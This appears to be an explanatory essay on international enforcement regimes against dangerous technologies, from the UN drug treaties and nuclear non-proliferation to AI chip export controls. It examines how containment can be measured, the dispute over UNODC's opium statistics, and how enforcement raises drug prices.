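# International enforcement regimes for dangerous technologies: containment, leakage and the case of AI

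## What an enforcement regime is and what it means to contain a problem

An international enforcement regime is a set of international rules and the detection, penalties and supply restrictions that back them. Governments have built such regimes against heroin and cocaine, against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, against the gases that thin the ozone layer and, most recently, against the export of advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Few of these regimes have ended the activity they target. Some have kept it below the level it would otherwise have reached, or delayed it for years, and people who study them disagree about how much that is worth. The disagreement matters for AI because many proposals for governing dangerous AI systems borrow from arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look for lessons in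 nuclear history.

Political scientists usually define a regime as a set of "implicit or explicit principles, norms, rules, and decision-making ..." on which the expectations of states converge, a definition quoted in E-International Relations' *International Regimes as Concept*. A regime can also exist only on paper. In *The Study of International Regimes*, Levy, Young and Zurn (1995) call a regime a "dead letter" when its rules are explicit but expectations do not converge on them, and they mention the many truce agreements in Bosnia. The narrower phrase "enforcement regime" was in use by 2005, when the Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy group, organised a seminar on "Global Enforcement Regimes".

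### Four working parts

An enforcement regime has four parts, which are a rule, control of supply, detection and punishment. The rule is seldom a flat ban. Parties to the 1961 UN drug treaty must confine drugs to medical and scientific purposes, and the nuclear treaty leaves five states with their nuclear weapons. By contrast, Kellman (2001) points out in *WMD Proliferation* that the chemical and biological weapons treaties prohibit use and possession without reservation. The type of rule affects the other three parts, because an inspector who finds a stock of nerve gas has normally found a violation, whereas one who finds morphine or enriched uranium still has to work out what it is for.

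Supply controls are licences, quotas and export restrictions on anyone who makes, moves or sells a controlled item. They are most effective at a chokepoint, a stage of production that few suppliers control and that is hard to bypass. For a nuclear bomb, the chokepoint is fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. Leakage is whatever still reaches forbidden users despite the controls.

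Detection ranges from customs searches and informers to formal verification, which means using inspections, records or technical means to check whether a party keeps the rule. Some treaties can largely do without inspectors. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, and a member that loses from another's breach can bring a claim itself. Disarmament needs independent inspection, according to the same paper, because every state has an interest in every other state's compliance. A hidden stockpile also has no immediate victim to complain.

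Punishing violations is hard because there is no international police force. Kellman describes an indirect system in which states promise to enforce international prohibitions through their own courts, and uses a hypothetical case to show how it can fail. A laboratory tests ways of spreading plague and ships something abroad. Its host country has joined the biological weapons treaty but never passed a law against developing such weapons. The country is in breach of the treaty, but the laboratory's staff have committed no crime. Other states generally cannot demand police help either, because formal legal assistance requires the act to be a crime in both countries. When the violator is a state, the remedy is political: sanctions, lost standing or, in extreme cases, force.

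National AI law has similar gaps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that prohibitions on general-purpose AI rarely come with any means of detecting a breach. It counts nine bodies as dedicated AI regulators, but five of them, including the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, have no enforcement powers.

Some statistical evidence suggests that enforcement mechanisms matter. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, collected 224 primary studies of treaties and pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality ones in a meta-analysis. They found that most treaties failed, except those on trade and finance and those with enforcement mechanisms. This is encouraging for enforcement, but states choose which treaties include penalties, and they may include them mainly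 where they already intend to comply. Poirier and Hoffman, in their policy brief *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, say only that enforcement mechanisms "could" make treaties in other fields, such as the environment, more effective.

### Five regimes

The UN drug regime rests on three conventions: the Single Convention of 1961, which merged the older narcotics treaties; a 1971 convention, which added synthetic drugs such as amphetamines; and a 1988 convention against cross-border trafficking (Sweenie, 2014, *The Relationship between Norms and Hegemony*). According to *The Modernization of Treaty Regimes* (Bewley-Taylor and Fitzmaurice, 2017), the regime aims to keep medicines available and to minimise and ultimately eliminate the illicit market, chiefly by acting against supply. The emphasis on supply is older than the bans. *Change is Possible* (Paoli, Greenfield and Reuter)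 dates it to the regime's beginnings and finds that the regime's key principle until 1961 was regulation.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 commits states without nuclear weapons to stay without them, and exempts the five that had tested a device before 1967. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. In the terms of *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the treaty supplies the political and legal commitments, and the agency provides independent verification. The agency can refer a violation to political bodies, but *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that a state with a Security Council veto can shield itself or an ally.

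The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban whole classes of weapons for their members. Both require members to pass national laws with penalties. The chemical treaty has a standing inspectorate to detect violations, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, but the biological treaty has none.

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phase out chlorofluorocarbons and other gases that destroy the ozone layer. Levy and colleagues call this a "classic" regime, meaning that states both cite the rules and mostly follow them. They judge its initial measures grossly inadequate, but members tightened the rules as knowledge of the problem improved.

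Unlike the other regimes discussed here, United States export controls on AI chips are not based on a treaty. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other destinations, and it has revised the rules several times. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes the aim as maintaining the American advantage in AI by controlling the hardware that the leading systems need. One country's law can work as an international regime only to the extent that the country and its allies control the supply of the technology.

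### Compute, weights and frontier models

A current AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called *weights* or parameters. A developer sets the weights by *training*, in which the model processes enormous quantities of text, images or other data and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights step by step to improve its output.

*Compute* is the computing power needed to do this and to run the finished model. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Analysts often count it in *H100-equivalents* so that they can add up different kinds of chip. One H100-equivalent is the compute of a single H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia.

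*Frontier models* are the most capable models of their day. Hatz uses "frontier AI" to mean highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks. Some developers keep their models' weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download the *open-weight* model and run it on their own machines.

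Enforcement is much more likely to work on chips than on model weights. Chips have to be manufactured in elaborate plants, shipped and plugged in, whereas weights are a file that a thief can copy without removing the original. Vermeer compares the histories of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that non-physical assets are far harder to govern and that effective regimes have mostly concentrated on physical ones. Several proposals in Hatz's review accordingly treat advanced chips as the fissile material of AI. The comparison has a weakness because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy, and a forbidden use of a chip can look much like a permitted one.

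### Nadelmann on why some prohibitions succeed

*Global prohibition regimes* (Nadelmann, 1990) gives the standard account of how such bans spread across the world. It compares norms against piracy, slavery, counterfeiting, drug trafficking, aircraft hijacking and the killing of endangered animals. In each case, both international law and the criminal law of individual states forbid the activity. Arms control treaties and export controls fit this pattern only in part, since much of their purpose is to restrain governments.

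Nadelmann finds two main reasons why states form such regimes. The practical one is that a state acting alone, or with a single partner, cannot deal with crime that crosses borders. The other is moral and emotional, with motives that include religious belief, humanitarian feeling, conscience, fear, prejudice and the urge to convert others. Power also matters, since the norms that become global tend to mirror the criminal laws of the states that have dominated international society.

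The regimes also tend to pass through the same stages, according to the article quoted in the reading notes *Nadelman* (2008). In the first stage, most societies regard the activity as legitimate under some conditions, and states often take part in it. In the second, jurists, religious groups and other "moral entrepreneurs" recast it as an evil, and open government involvement becomes harder to defend. In the third, campaigners press every state to criminalise it and to sign conventions. If they succeed, the fourth stage brings criminal laws and police action across much of the world, coordinated by international bodies. Only some regimes reach a fifth stage, in which the activity shrinks until it persists "only on a small scale and in obscure locations". Drug control has reached the fourth stage but not the fifth.

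Whether a regime gets that far depends partly on commitment and resources, but Nadelmann adds a third condition, the vulnerability of the activity to enforcement. A hijacker has to get a weapon onto an aircraft, usually through an airport where guards can search every passenger, and the crime is obvious as soon as it begins. A drug sale takes a few minutes between two willing people, neither of whom has any reason to call the police. A government that was equally committed to stopping both and spent the same on each would still do much better against hijackers. Vulnerability can also change over time, as when cheap colour printing makes counterfeiting easier until banknotes carry holograms.

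The idea is persuasive, but it becomes circular if the only evidence that an activity was vulnerable is that enforcement worked. To apply it to a new technology, an analyst has to judge vulnerability beforehand, from features such as how many people must cooperate, how visible their equipment is, whether anyone will report them and how badly buyers want the product.

*Defining Crimes in a Global Age* (2020) raises two further objections to the literature on prohibition regimes. The first is that it looks at which states have joined a treaty and neglects how differently they carry it out. The second is that it treats each state as a single actor, when ministries, police forces, courts and campaign groups have conflicting aims. Both objections seem right, and the first does more to undermine claims of success, because the number of signatories is a poor measure of how much of the banned thing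 is in circulation. Treating the drug trade as the model for every ban is the opposite mistake. Caulkins (2025) compares prohibitions across many fields and rejects as a myth the belief that they necessarily fail or create violent illegal markets. Bans on drugs, gambling and counterfeit goods do create large illegal markets, but this doesn't prove that a ban on something else would.

### Elimination and the kinds of containment

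Elimination means reducing violations to zero, or so near zero that the harm disappears. Containment means limiting or delaying a problem without ending it. An enforcement regime can do this in at least four ways. It can keep violations below the level they would otherwise reach, slow their growth, delay them, or restrict them to fewer or less dangerous actors.

An invented example helps to separate them. Suppose that 100 groups have a forbidden capability and that, with no regime, the number would double every year. One regime holds the number at half what it would have been. Another still starts with 100 groups but cuts growth to 50 per cent a year.

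| Year | No regime | Level halved | Growth slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 225 |
| 3 | 800 | 400 | 338 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 800 | 506 |

Violations rise every year under both regimes, so anyone comparing only "before" with "after" would call both failures. Yet by year 4 the regime that slows growth has prevented about two thirds of the violations that would otherwise exist. Halving the level is equivalent to a one-year delay, as the table shows (the third column is the second moved down a row), but only because violations double annually. In a market that has stopped growing, halving the level is a lasting gain, while a delay only provides time, and its value depends on how people use that time.

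A table of this kind does not show whether a regime has restricted a technology to fewer or less dangerous actors. Ten governments with nuclear weapons count the same as ten terrorist groups with them. A regime could do a great deal of good without lowering the number of violators if it kept out the ones most likely to cause a catastrophe.

Observers can see elimination directly, even if they disagree about its cause. To judge containment, they must compare what happened with what would have happened without the regime, which they cannot observe. For a lower level, they must estimate a quantity; for slower growth, a trend; for delay, a date; and for restriction, a list of the actors who would have obtained the technology. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization. It looked rather ineffective when judged by its slow progress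 over twenty years in removing trade barriers other than tariffs, but considerably better when compared with what trade would have been like without it.

One way to estimate what would have happened without a regime is a natural experiment, which compares situations that are alike except for the regime, or periods before and after a change in its rules. Levy and colleagues cite oil pollution at sea before and after regulators introduced standards for ships' equipment. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* applies the same reasoning to a treaty on smoking. It uses a statistical test of whether the trend in cigarette consumption changed when the treaty arrived, and compares the actual figures with a forecast. It also separates the effect of the treaty from the effects of the policies the treaty promotes, because a policy may well reduce smoking in a country that would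 have adopted it anyway, and the treaty did not cause that reduction. In any before-and-after comparison, something else may also have changed in the same year.

The other way is a thought experiment in which analysts reconstruct the main actors' decisions and ask, at each turning point, what they would have done without the regime. Comparing forecasts from the time with what happened is easier, but it doesn't isolate the treaty's effect. President Kennedy predicted that by the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons, and Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them. The difference is evidence of containment, but Kennedy may have been too pessimistic, and some states may have held back because of cost or an ally's protection. Vermeer also notes that Atoms for Peace, an American programme to share civilian nuclear technology, likely sped up proliferation even as it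 produced important elements of the later regime.

A thought experiment is most open to dispute when the party proposing it also has a regime to defend. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) uses one to support its view that the drug problem is contained. Its *Confronting unintended consequences* (2009) argues that illegality keeps street drugs too scarce and expensive for most people in developing countries, and that without prohibition sellers would develop markets there too.

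## Measuring containment: the dispute over the drug treaties

Antonio Maria Costa, who directed UNODC in 2008, made the clearest official claim that a regime had contained a problem without solving it. In 1998 the UN General Assembly had committed its members to strategies for "eliminating or reducing significantly" illicit coca, cannabis and opium crops by 2008, but that year they were still far from doing so. Costa admitted this in UNODC's *Making drug control 'fit for purpose'* (2008), a paper for the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs, but argued that governments had held drug use to a small part of the world's population.

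As evidence, Costa first compared illicit drug use with tobacco use. Fewer than 5 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 took an illicit drug at least once a year, and about 0.6 per cent were problem users, while about 30 per cent of adults used tobacco, which is addictive and legal. Without the treaties, he wrote, it was "not fanciful" to imagine drug use spreading as far. He also compared opium production before and after a century of control, which began with an international meeting in Shanghai in 1909 and a first treaty in 1912. World output, legal and illegal combined, fell by 70 per cent, from about 41,600 tonnes in 1906/07 to 12,600 tonnes in 2007, while the population roughly quadrupled. Costa called this "nothing but a major success of the control system".

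Costa used today's tobacco market and the opium market of 1907 as stand-ins for a world without the treaties. Both have problems.

### Tobacco as a stand-in

The tobacco figure was itself imprecise. A few months later, UNODC's *2008 World Drug Report* put it at 25 per cent. A bigger problem is that tobacco's popularity may be a cause of its legality as well as a result. Paoli and colleagues argue that tobacco and alcohol escaped international control because people in powerful Western countries already used and accepted them. If so, tobacco is a poor guide to how many people would take heroin if shops sold it.

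Opium is a better guide, since it was legal almost everywhere until the late nineteenth century, but it gives very different answers. UNODC estimates that in 1907/08, 5.4 per cent of people in China used opiates, compared with 0.4 per cent in India and 0.2 per cent in the United States. The Chinese figure also depends on who counts as a user. The historian R. K. Newman, whose estimates Paoli and colleagues use, concluded that about 60 per cent of Chinese men and 40 per cent of Chinese women smoked a little opium on festive occasions, roughly 15 grams a year, and that about 6 per cent of adults were dependent. Costa's 5 per cent counts anyone who has taken a drug at least once in the past twelve months. By that standard, about half of Chinese adults were opium users in 1906, a larger share than smoke tobacco today.

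Costa was right that drug use could plausibly reach the level of tobacco use, because it did in at least one large country. But it didn't in other countries where opium was easy to buy, so the tobacco comparison describes a possible level of use rather than an estimated one.

The 5 per cent figure is also uncertain. The International Drug Policy Consortium, a network of organisations that campaign for drug policy reform, examined the data in its reply, *The 2008 World Drug Report* (2008). UNODC had sent governments 205 questionnaires. Only 109 came back with the section on drug use, and just over half of those, about 60, answered most of the key questions. UNODC filled some gaps from other sources, but the Consortium warned that the true share of users could be higher.

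The missing figures could have been low as easily as high, but the Consortium had a reason to suspect an undercount. Illicit opium production had doubled since 1998 and UNODC reported stable demand, yet prices were falling only slowly. Costa thought someone was storing the surplus. The Consortium thought this unlikely, given the risk of holding so much contraband for years, and suggested that there might be more users than UNODC knew about. Later events make Costa's explanation look more plausible. Afghan opium production fell by 95 per cent in 2023 after a ban, and in June 2026 UNODC's Chloé Carpentier estimated that stocks in and around the country would last until the end of the year, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). Traffickers evidently can store opiates on that scale, though this doesn't prove that they were doing so in 2007.

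### 1907 as a stand-in

The opium comparison looks stronger because it compares a drug with itself. Its weak point is the figure for China, which accounted for 35,290 of the 41,600 tonnes. The Chinese delegation at Shanghai supplied that figure, and the Transnational Institute notes in *Rewriting history* (2008) that British delegates disputed it at the time. In 1910 the *British Medical Journal* called such figures "rough estimates or mere expressions of opinion". The estimates the institute collected for nearby years are much lower. The table shows how Costa's 70 per cent changes if each one replaces China's 1906/07 figure and production outside China stays at about 6,300 tonnes.

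| Year of the Chinese estimate | China (tonnes) | World (tonnes) | World output in 2007 by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1904 | 16,300 | 22,600 | 44% lower |
| 1906/07 | 35,290 | 41,600 | 70% lower |
| 1908 | 22,200 | 28,500 | 56% lower |
| 1911 | 4,000 | 10,300 | 22% higher |

The fair baseline is 1904 rather than 1911, because by 1911 China had spent five years suppressing opium. Starting from 1904 makes the fall considerably smaller. Chinese opium also had only 30 to 70 per cent of the morphine in modern opium, so a tonne in 1907 was not equivalent to a tonne in 2007. But Newman puts Chinese consumption in 1906 at over 48,000 tonnes, even higher than the disputed figure. World output per person also fell sharply from any baseline before the suppression campaign, by about 86 per cent even from 1904. The Transnational Institute, which regards the whole comparison as an attempt to rewrite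 history, accepts that the world produced more opium then than now.

How much the treaties contributed to the decline is a separate question. UNODC published its estimates of opiate users country by country, so the global rate can be recalculated without China. Worldwide, the share of people using opiates fell from 1.5 per cent in 1907/08 to 0.25 per cent in 2006. Outside China, it went from 0.28 to 0.27 per cent. Use fell steeply in several other Asian countries but rose elsewhere, including in the United States, where it roughly doubled. These numbers are shaky, because UNODC had to guess the 1907/08 rate for about half the world's population. Still, on UNODC's estimates, most of the century's decline in opiate use took place in China.

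The choice of drug matters as much as the choice of year. The Transnational Institute notes that legal manufacturers made about 15 tonnes of cocaine in 1903, while illegal ones made 994 tonnes in 2007. Costa acknowledged that cocaine and cannabis use had grown over the century, but argued that it might have grown far more without the treaties. That may be true, but on this reasoning no trend in drug use could disprove the claim of containment, since a fall would count as success and any rise could be described as smaller than it would otherwise have been.

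Total opium production also includes medical use. The Consortium considers changes in medicine the most important reason for the decline. In 1907 opium was a household remedy, as aspirin is now, taken for headaches, diarrhoea, malaria and much else. Antibiotics, drugs for specific diseases and clean water gradually replaced it. The Transnational Institute cites a Japanese report of 1909, which found that 93 per cent of opium smokers in Formosa (now Taiwan) had started for medical reasons. Some of the decline is even a failure of the regime, which is also supposed to keep medicines available. The institute cites a World Health Organization estimate that medical morphine use would rise fivefold if every country met its patients' needs.

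### What brought opium down

Paoli and colleagues find that the decline in opiate use often began before the laws restricting it. In the United States, opiate addiction peaked in the 1890s at 4.6 people per thousand and then fell as doctors learned to prescribe less, well before the first federal restrictions of 1914. British consumption also began to fall before Parliament acted. On Java, about one person in 20 used opium in the 1880s, but only one in 600 did by 1928, as opium became old-fashioned, although the Dutch colonial government sold it throughout. The Japanese administration on Formosa was stricter. It registered existing addicts, rationed their opium and refused to sell to anyone else. The number of registered addicts fell from 170,000 in 1900 to fewer than 25,000 thirty years later.

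China suppressed opium twice. An imperial edict of 1906 ordered growers to cut production in equal steps over nine years, and Britain agreed to reduce exports from India in parallel. The policy worked, to almost everyone's surprise, until the central government lost control of the country after about 1915 and warlords began to fund themselves by taxing opium. The Communists suppressed the drug again between 1949 and 1952. In the second half of 1952 alone, they arrested over 80,000 traffickers and sentenced at least 880 to death. Paoli and colleagues again give at least as much weight to penicillin and opium's declining social status as to enforcement.

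The treaties contributed little to either campaign. The first began before the Shanghai meeting, and by the Transnational Institute's figures Chinese production had collapsed by 1911, a year before the first treaty. The Communist government didn't join the UN drug conventions until 1985. By the Consortium's account, opium and heroin returned to China with the market reforms of the 1980s. China therefore had little opium while it was outside the regime, and its heroin market was growing around the time it joined. This suggests that treaty membership is a poor measure of control, though it hardly shows that joining made things worse.

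The early regime has a better claim to success with manufactured drugs. Until 1961, it mainly regulated trade. In the late 1920s, about 16 tonnes of morphine and heroin a year leaked out of legal production, some of it through well-known companies. The League of Nations, which ran the system, introduced import certificates, used them to trace suspicious shipments and named the firms responsible. The companies had reputations to protect and mostly gave in. Legal heroin production fell from several tonnes a year in the 1920s to 60 kilograms in 1949. Paoli and colleagues attribute this partly to the structure of the market, in which a few large companies made the drugs and governments often sold the opium. Heroin's growing association with crime also helped. But criminals with clandestine factories replaced the companies, and public pressure did not work on them.

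The decline can't be divided exactly among its causes, but the dates limit how much the later treaties can explain. UNODC's own series puts world opium production at 16,600 tonnes in 1934. About 86 per cent of the fall between 1906/07 and 2007 had happened by then, two years before the first treaty to demand criminal punishment for traffickers and 27 years before the convention on which the present system rests. The regulated trade of the early period accounts for some of the decline, but national action in China, medical progress and changing tastes probably account for most of it. Paoli and colleagues similarly conclude that policy contributed to the reductions, but that changed perceptions of opiates contributed more.

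Comparing 1907 with 2007 also leaves out what happened in between. Heroin use in the West was very low for two decades after the Second World War, then rose sharply in the late 1960s and 1970s, just after the treaties became stricter. Paoli and colleagues find that the stricter rules did not prevent this expansion, but they see no sign that the rules caused it.

### What UNODC and its critics agree on

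UNODC claimed less about cause than Costa's phrase "major success" suggests. Costa wrote in his own paper that there is "no statistical foundation to claim a causal relationship" between the UN's goals and the levelling off of drug markets in the decade since 1998. UNODC also conceded in the historical chapter of the *2008 World Drug Report* that there is "no way to tell" what the world would have been like without the control system, and that the world is too complicated to credit containment to that system alone. The Consortium, which had long called the causal claim "methodologically weak", welcomed this. It also noted that Costa warned in his preface to the same volume that progress would unravel without urgent action, which makes sense only if the controls were responsible for the progress.

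Yet the Consortium preferred containment to elimination as an aim, calling containment a "more reasonable articulation of what is possible" through government action and international agreements. A government that aims only to contain drug use accepts that some people will go on using drugs, so it can spend money on keeping them alive and healthy without appearing to admit defeat. The Consortium's objection was to the evidence that drug use had been contained and that the treaties were responsible.

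### The figures since 2008

Drug use has since passed Costa's 5 per cent line. An estimated 331 million people used drugs in 2024, or 6.2 per cent of those aged 15 to 64, up from 5.2 per cent a decade earlier, according to UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026). UNODC's estimate for 2006/07 was 208 million people, or 4.8 per cent. Cannabis is still the most common drug, with 256 million users, followed by opioids with 63 million.

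The number of users grew by 34 per cent in the last decade. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) attributes this to more drug use, better data and population growth. The share of people using drugs rose by only about 19 per cent, so population growth accounts for roughly two fifths of the increase in numbers. The other three fifths includes both new users and users whom UNODC had previously missed. If UNODC had missed many of them, the 5 per cent figure for 2008 was too low, as the Consortium suspected.

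Costa's other measure, illicit opium production, has moved in the opposite direction. It was 2,100 tonnes in 2025, almost 80 per cent below its 2017 peak, according to UNODC's *List of findings*. By tonnage this is a great success, but once again a national government was mainly responsible, in this case Afghanistan's, which imposed a ban in 2022. Opium production is also no longer a good measure of the opioid problem, because traffickers are turning to synthetic opioids, which don't require poppies.

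In *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026), the Consortium takes the new figures as proof that punitive drug control has "utterly failed to achieve its stated objectives". This is plainly correct if the objective is to confine drugs to medicine and science, but it doesn't follow that containment has failed. The Consortium rightly asked Costa for evidence of cause in 2008, yet it offers no estimate of what drug use would have been without the treaties.

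### A better test

To test containment soundly, researchers have to choose the measure and the starting date before they see the results. UNODC had a ten-year target in 1998 but made a hundred-year comparison in 2008, and it would probably not have gone back to 1906 if the ten-year figures had been good. The baseline should be an average over several years, since a single year may be a peak. The definition of a user has to stay the same, and the margin of error has to be smaller than the change, which is doubtful for a rise of one percentage point based on patchy returns.

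A comparison group is harder to find, because 96 per cent of countries had joined the 1961 convention by 2008, leaving almost no non-members. Changes in national law can still provide natural experiments, as they now do for cannabis. The Consortium counts more than 380 million people living in places that legally regulate its non-medical use, including Canada, Germany and many American states. Comparing levels of use there with levels elsewhere would repeat the mistake with tobacco, because voters are more likely to legalise a drug that many of them already take. A better study would compare how use changed after legalisation with how it changed over the same years in similar places that kept the ban. Even that study would measure the effect of national bans on cannabis, and would provide much weaker evidence about heroin or the treaties themselves.

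## How enforcement against suppliers raises prices, and where the effect runs out

If the drug treaties hold down drug use, as Costa claimed, they do so largely through price. Police and customs officers seize only part of the supply, and few people go to prison merely for using drugs, but illegality can make a drug much more expensive and harder to find. The standard account of how this happens is Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman's "Risks and Prices" (1986). In *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (2010), Caulkins and Reuter compare that account with the next 25 years of evidence and conclude that it is right about the long run but incomplete.

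### Risk as a cost of doing business

Dealers sell drugs to make money, and enforcement imposes costs on them that legal sellers don't have. One of these costs is the loss of seized drugs. If officers seize a third of all shipments year after year, traffickers must send 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that users consume, and they charge more for that kilogram to cover the half-kilogram they lose.

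Drug dealers also want extra pay for risking prison, or injury and death at the hands of other criminals, just as miners and deep-sea divers earn more than construction workers because their work is riskier. Suppose a dealer would agree to serve a prison term only for $500,000, and has a 50 per cent chance of having to serve one. The dealer then needs an extra $250,000 to make the job worthwhile. Dealers who can't get that much leave the trade, supply shrinks, and the price rises until it covers the risk for those who stay. Enforcement therefore works much like a tax, except that the government collects no revenue.

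Caulkins and Reuter estimated what made up the retail price of cocaine in the United States in 1990.

| Component | Share of retail price (%) |
|---|---|
| Wholesale price in Colombia | 1 |
| Importing | 12 |
| Labour | about 16 |
| Seized drugs and assets | 8–11 |
| Money laundering | 2–4 |
| Packaging, processing and storage | about 2 |
| Compensation for the risk of prison | 24 |
| Compensation for the risk of violence | 33 |

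The figure for violence comes from Washington in the late 1980s, when the cocaine trade was unusually violent, so it may be too high for other times and places. But most of the other items also exist only because cocaine is illegal. A courier company would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while the price of a kilogram of cocaine rose by about $13,500 on the way.

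Enforcement adds most to the price per gram at street level, because a street dealer spreads the risk over very little cocaine. In Caulkins and Reuter's illustration, a smuggler who demands $5 million a year for the risk and moves 500 kilograms needs $10 a gram. A street dealer who demands only $50,000 but sells half a kilogram needs $100 a gram. Actual prices follow this pattern, with a pure kilogram costing about $2,400 on leaving Colombia, $19,000 wholesale in Los Angeles and $122,000 on American streets. The pattern also suggests that destroying coca fields will raise street prices very little, since even a fivefold increase in the price of an ingredient that makes up 1 per cent of the street price adds only 4 per cent to it.

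### How far a price rise travels

That last calculation uses what economists call the additive model, in which each dealer passes on only the dollar amount of the extra cost. In the multiplicative model, dealers pass on the same percentage increase, because many of their costs depend on the value of the drugs rather than their weight. For example, an employee is more tempted to steal a package worth $75,000 than one worth $50,000.

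The difference is large. In a hypothetical example, a drug costs 10 at import and 100 on the street, and better border control raises the import price by half, to 15. The effect on use depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which consumption changes when the price rises by 1 per cent. With a constant elasticity of −0.5, consumption is proportional to the price to the power −0.5, and sellers' revenue to the price to the power 0.5.

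| | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|
| New street price | 105 | 150 |
| Change in use | −2.4% | −18.4% |
| Change in sellers' revenue | +2.5% | +22.5% |

American cocaine prices in the 1980s and early 1990s fitted the multiplicative model well, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because prices were falling at both ends of the supply chain and a common cause, such as a larger market becoming more efficient, could have lowered both.

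A cocaine shortage between 2006 and 2009 is another test. *Scarcity without Leviathan* (Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo, 2019) reports that the American price per pure gram rose from $40 to $68 in deals of 10 to 50 grams, and from about $135 to about $185 in deals of two grams or less. If dealers had passed on only the extra $28, the street price would have been $163; if they had passed on the full 70 per cent increase, it would have been about $230. The actual price of about $185 was between the two, somewhat nearer $163. Other things that affect street prices may have changed in those three years, but the result agrees with Caulkins and Reuter's guess that the truth lies between the models.

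Dealers can also pass on a cost without changing the price by diluting the drug. *Covid-19 and child criminal exploitation in the UK* reports that wholesale prices of heroin and cocaine rose by up to £10,000 a kilogram in some regions, by one police officer's estimate, while street prices barely moved. The officer expected bulk buyers to add more adulterants. Researchers therefore prefer prices per pure gram, since a user who pays the usual amount for a weaker drug is paying more for each pure gram.

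### Less use, more revenue

In both columns of the invented example, people use less of the drug and sellers take in more money. This happens whenever demand is inelastic, meaning that consumption falls by a smaller percentage than the price rises. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) base their case against the war on drugs on this point in *The Market for Illegal Goods*. They show that, for small changes, the percentage change in revenue equals the percentage change in price multiplied by one plus the elasticity. At an elasticity of −0.5, a 1 per cent rise in price increases revenue by about half a per cent.

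In a competitive drug trade, higher revenue covers sellers' spending on guards, bribes and lost shipments and compensates them for years in prison, so it does not necessarily make them better off. Enforcement that reduces drug use therefore draws more resources into the drug business, and Becker and colleagues count those resources as a loss to society.

Suppose, for illustration, that users buy 1,000 doses at $100 each, and enforcement raises the price to $101. At an elasticity of −0.5 they buy 995, and total spending rises from $100,000 to about $100,500. Society has used up another $500 to prevent five doses, or $100 per dose, and users have lost five doses that they valued at about $100 each. The policy is therefore worthwhile only if each dose prevented would have done more than $200 of harm to others, twice what it was worth to the user, even before counting the cost of the police.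 This condition is hard to meet for a drug such as cannabis but easy for nerve gas, because the harm from one attack far exceeds anything a buyer would pay.

The result depends heavily on the price elasticity of demand, which is poorly known. Becker and colleagues take about −0.5 as the central estimate but call none of the estimates reliable, and Kuziemko and Levitt (2004), in *An empirical analysis of imprisoning drug offenders*, cite a range from −0.2 to −1.8. Demand also responds more strongly to price over time. For opium sold legally by colonial governments, Caulkins and Reuter cite short-run and long-run elasticities of −0.70 and nearly −1 in the Dutch East Indies, and −0.48 and −1.38 in Taiwan. If illegal drugs behave similarly, a sudden shortage will increase sellers' revenue, but a high price that lasts for decades might eventually reduce it.

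### Taxing a legal drug instead

Becker and colleagues compare prohibition with a tax on legal sales. Suppose enforcing a ban has raised the price of a drug from $10 to $100. The government could instead legalise the drug, tax it at slightly less than $90 and still punish anyone who sells it untaxed. Legal firms could then slightly undercut the black market, which would disappear. The price and use of the drug would stay about the same, but the $90 would go to the treasury instead of paying for smuggling and risk. The government could even reduce use further by setting a higher tax, if it raised the penalties for untaxed sales to match.

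The logic is sound, but two of its assumptions are doubtful. The first is that the government could keep untaxed sales as risky as all sales are now. Glaeser and Shleifer, whom Becker and colleagues cite, point out that a ban is easier to enforce in one respect, because finding the drug is itself evidence of a crime. If some heroin were legal, police would have to prove that a particular packet was untaxed.

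The other assumption is that legalisation would not greatly increase demand, though Becker and colleagues admit that the evidence on this is unclear. Some people avoid a drug at any price because it is illegal or disreputable. Legalisation could remove that reason, and the tax would have to be high enough to offset the added demand. The argument also does not apply to goods that should not exist at all, such as nerve gas, because a government that wants none in private hands has no use for a tax on it.

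Reducing demand avoids the revenue problem. If a persuasion campaign makes fewer people want a drug, use and revenue fall together, so Becker and colleagues see more point in such campaigns against illegal drugs than against goods the government can tax. In *Violence in Illicit Markets*, a study funded under a contract with the tobacco company Altria, Prieger and Kulick (2014) conclude that enforcement against buyers can also reduce sellers' revenue, even when demand is inelastic, because the risk lowers what buyers will pay.

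### Prices fell while prisons filled

Drug enforcement in the United States was a severe test of the theory. In 1980 the country's prisons held about 24,000 people whose most serious offence was a drug crime. By 2000 they held nearly 400,000, mostly for selling rather than using. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that a cocaine seller's risk of prison was plausibly more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985. Yet the price of cocaine, adjusted for purity and inflation, fell by three-quarters over the same period. Heroin prices also fell substantially.

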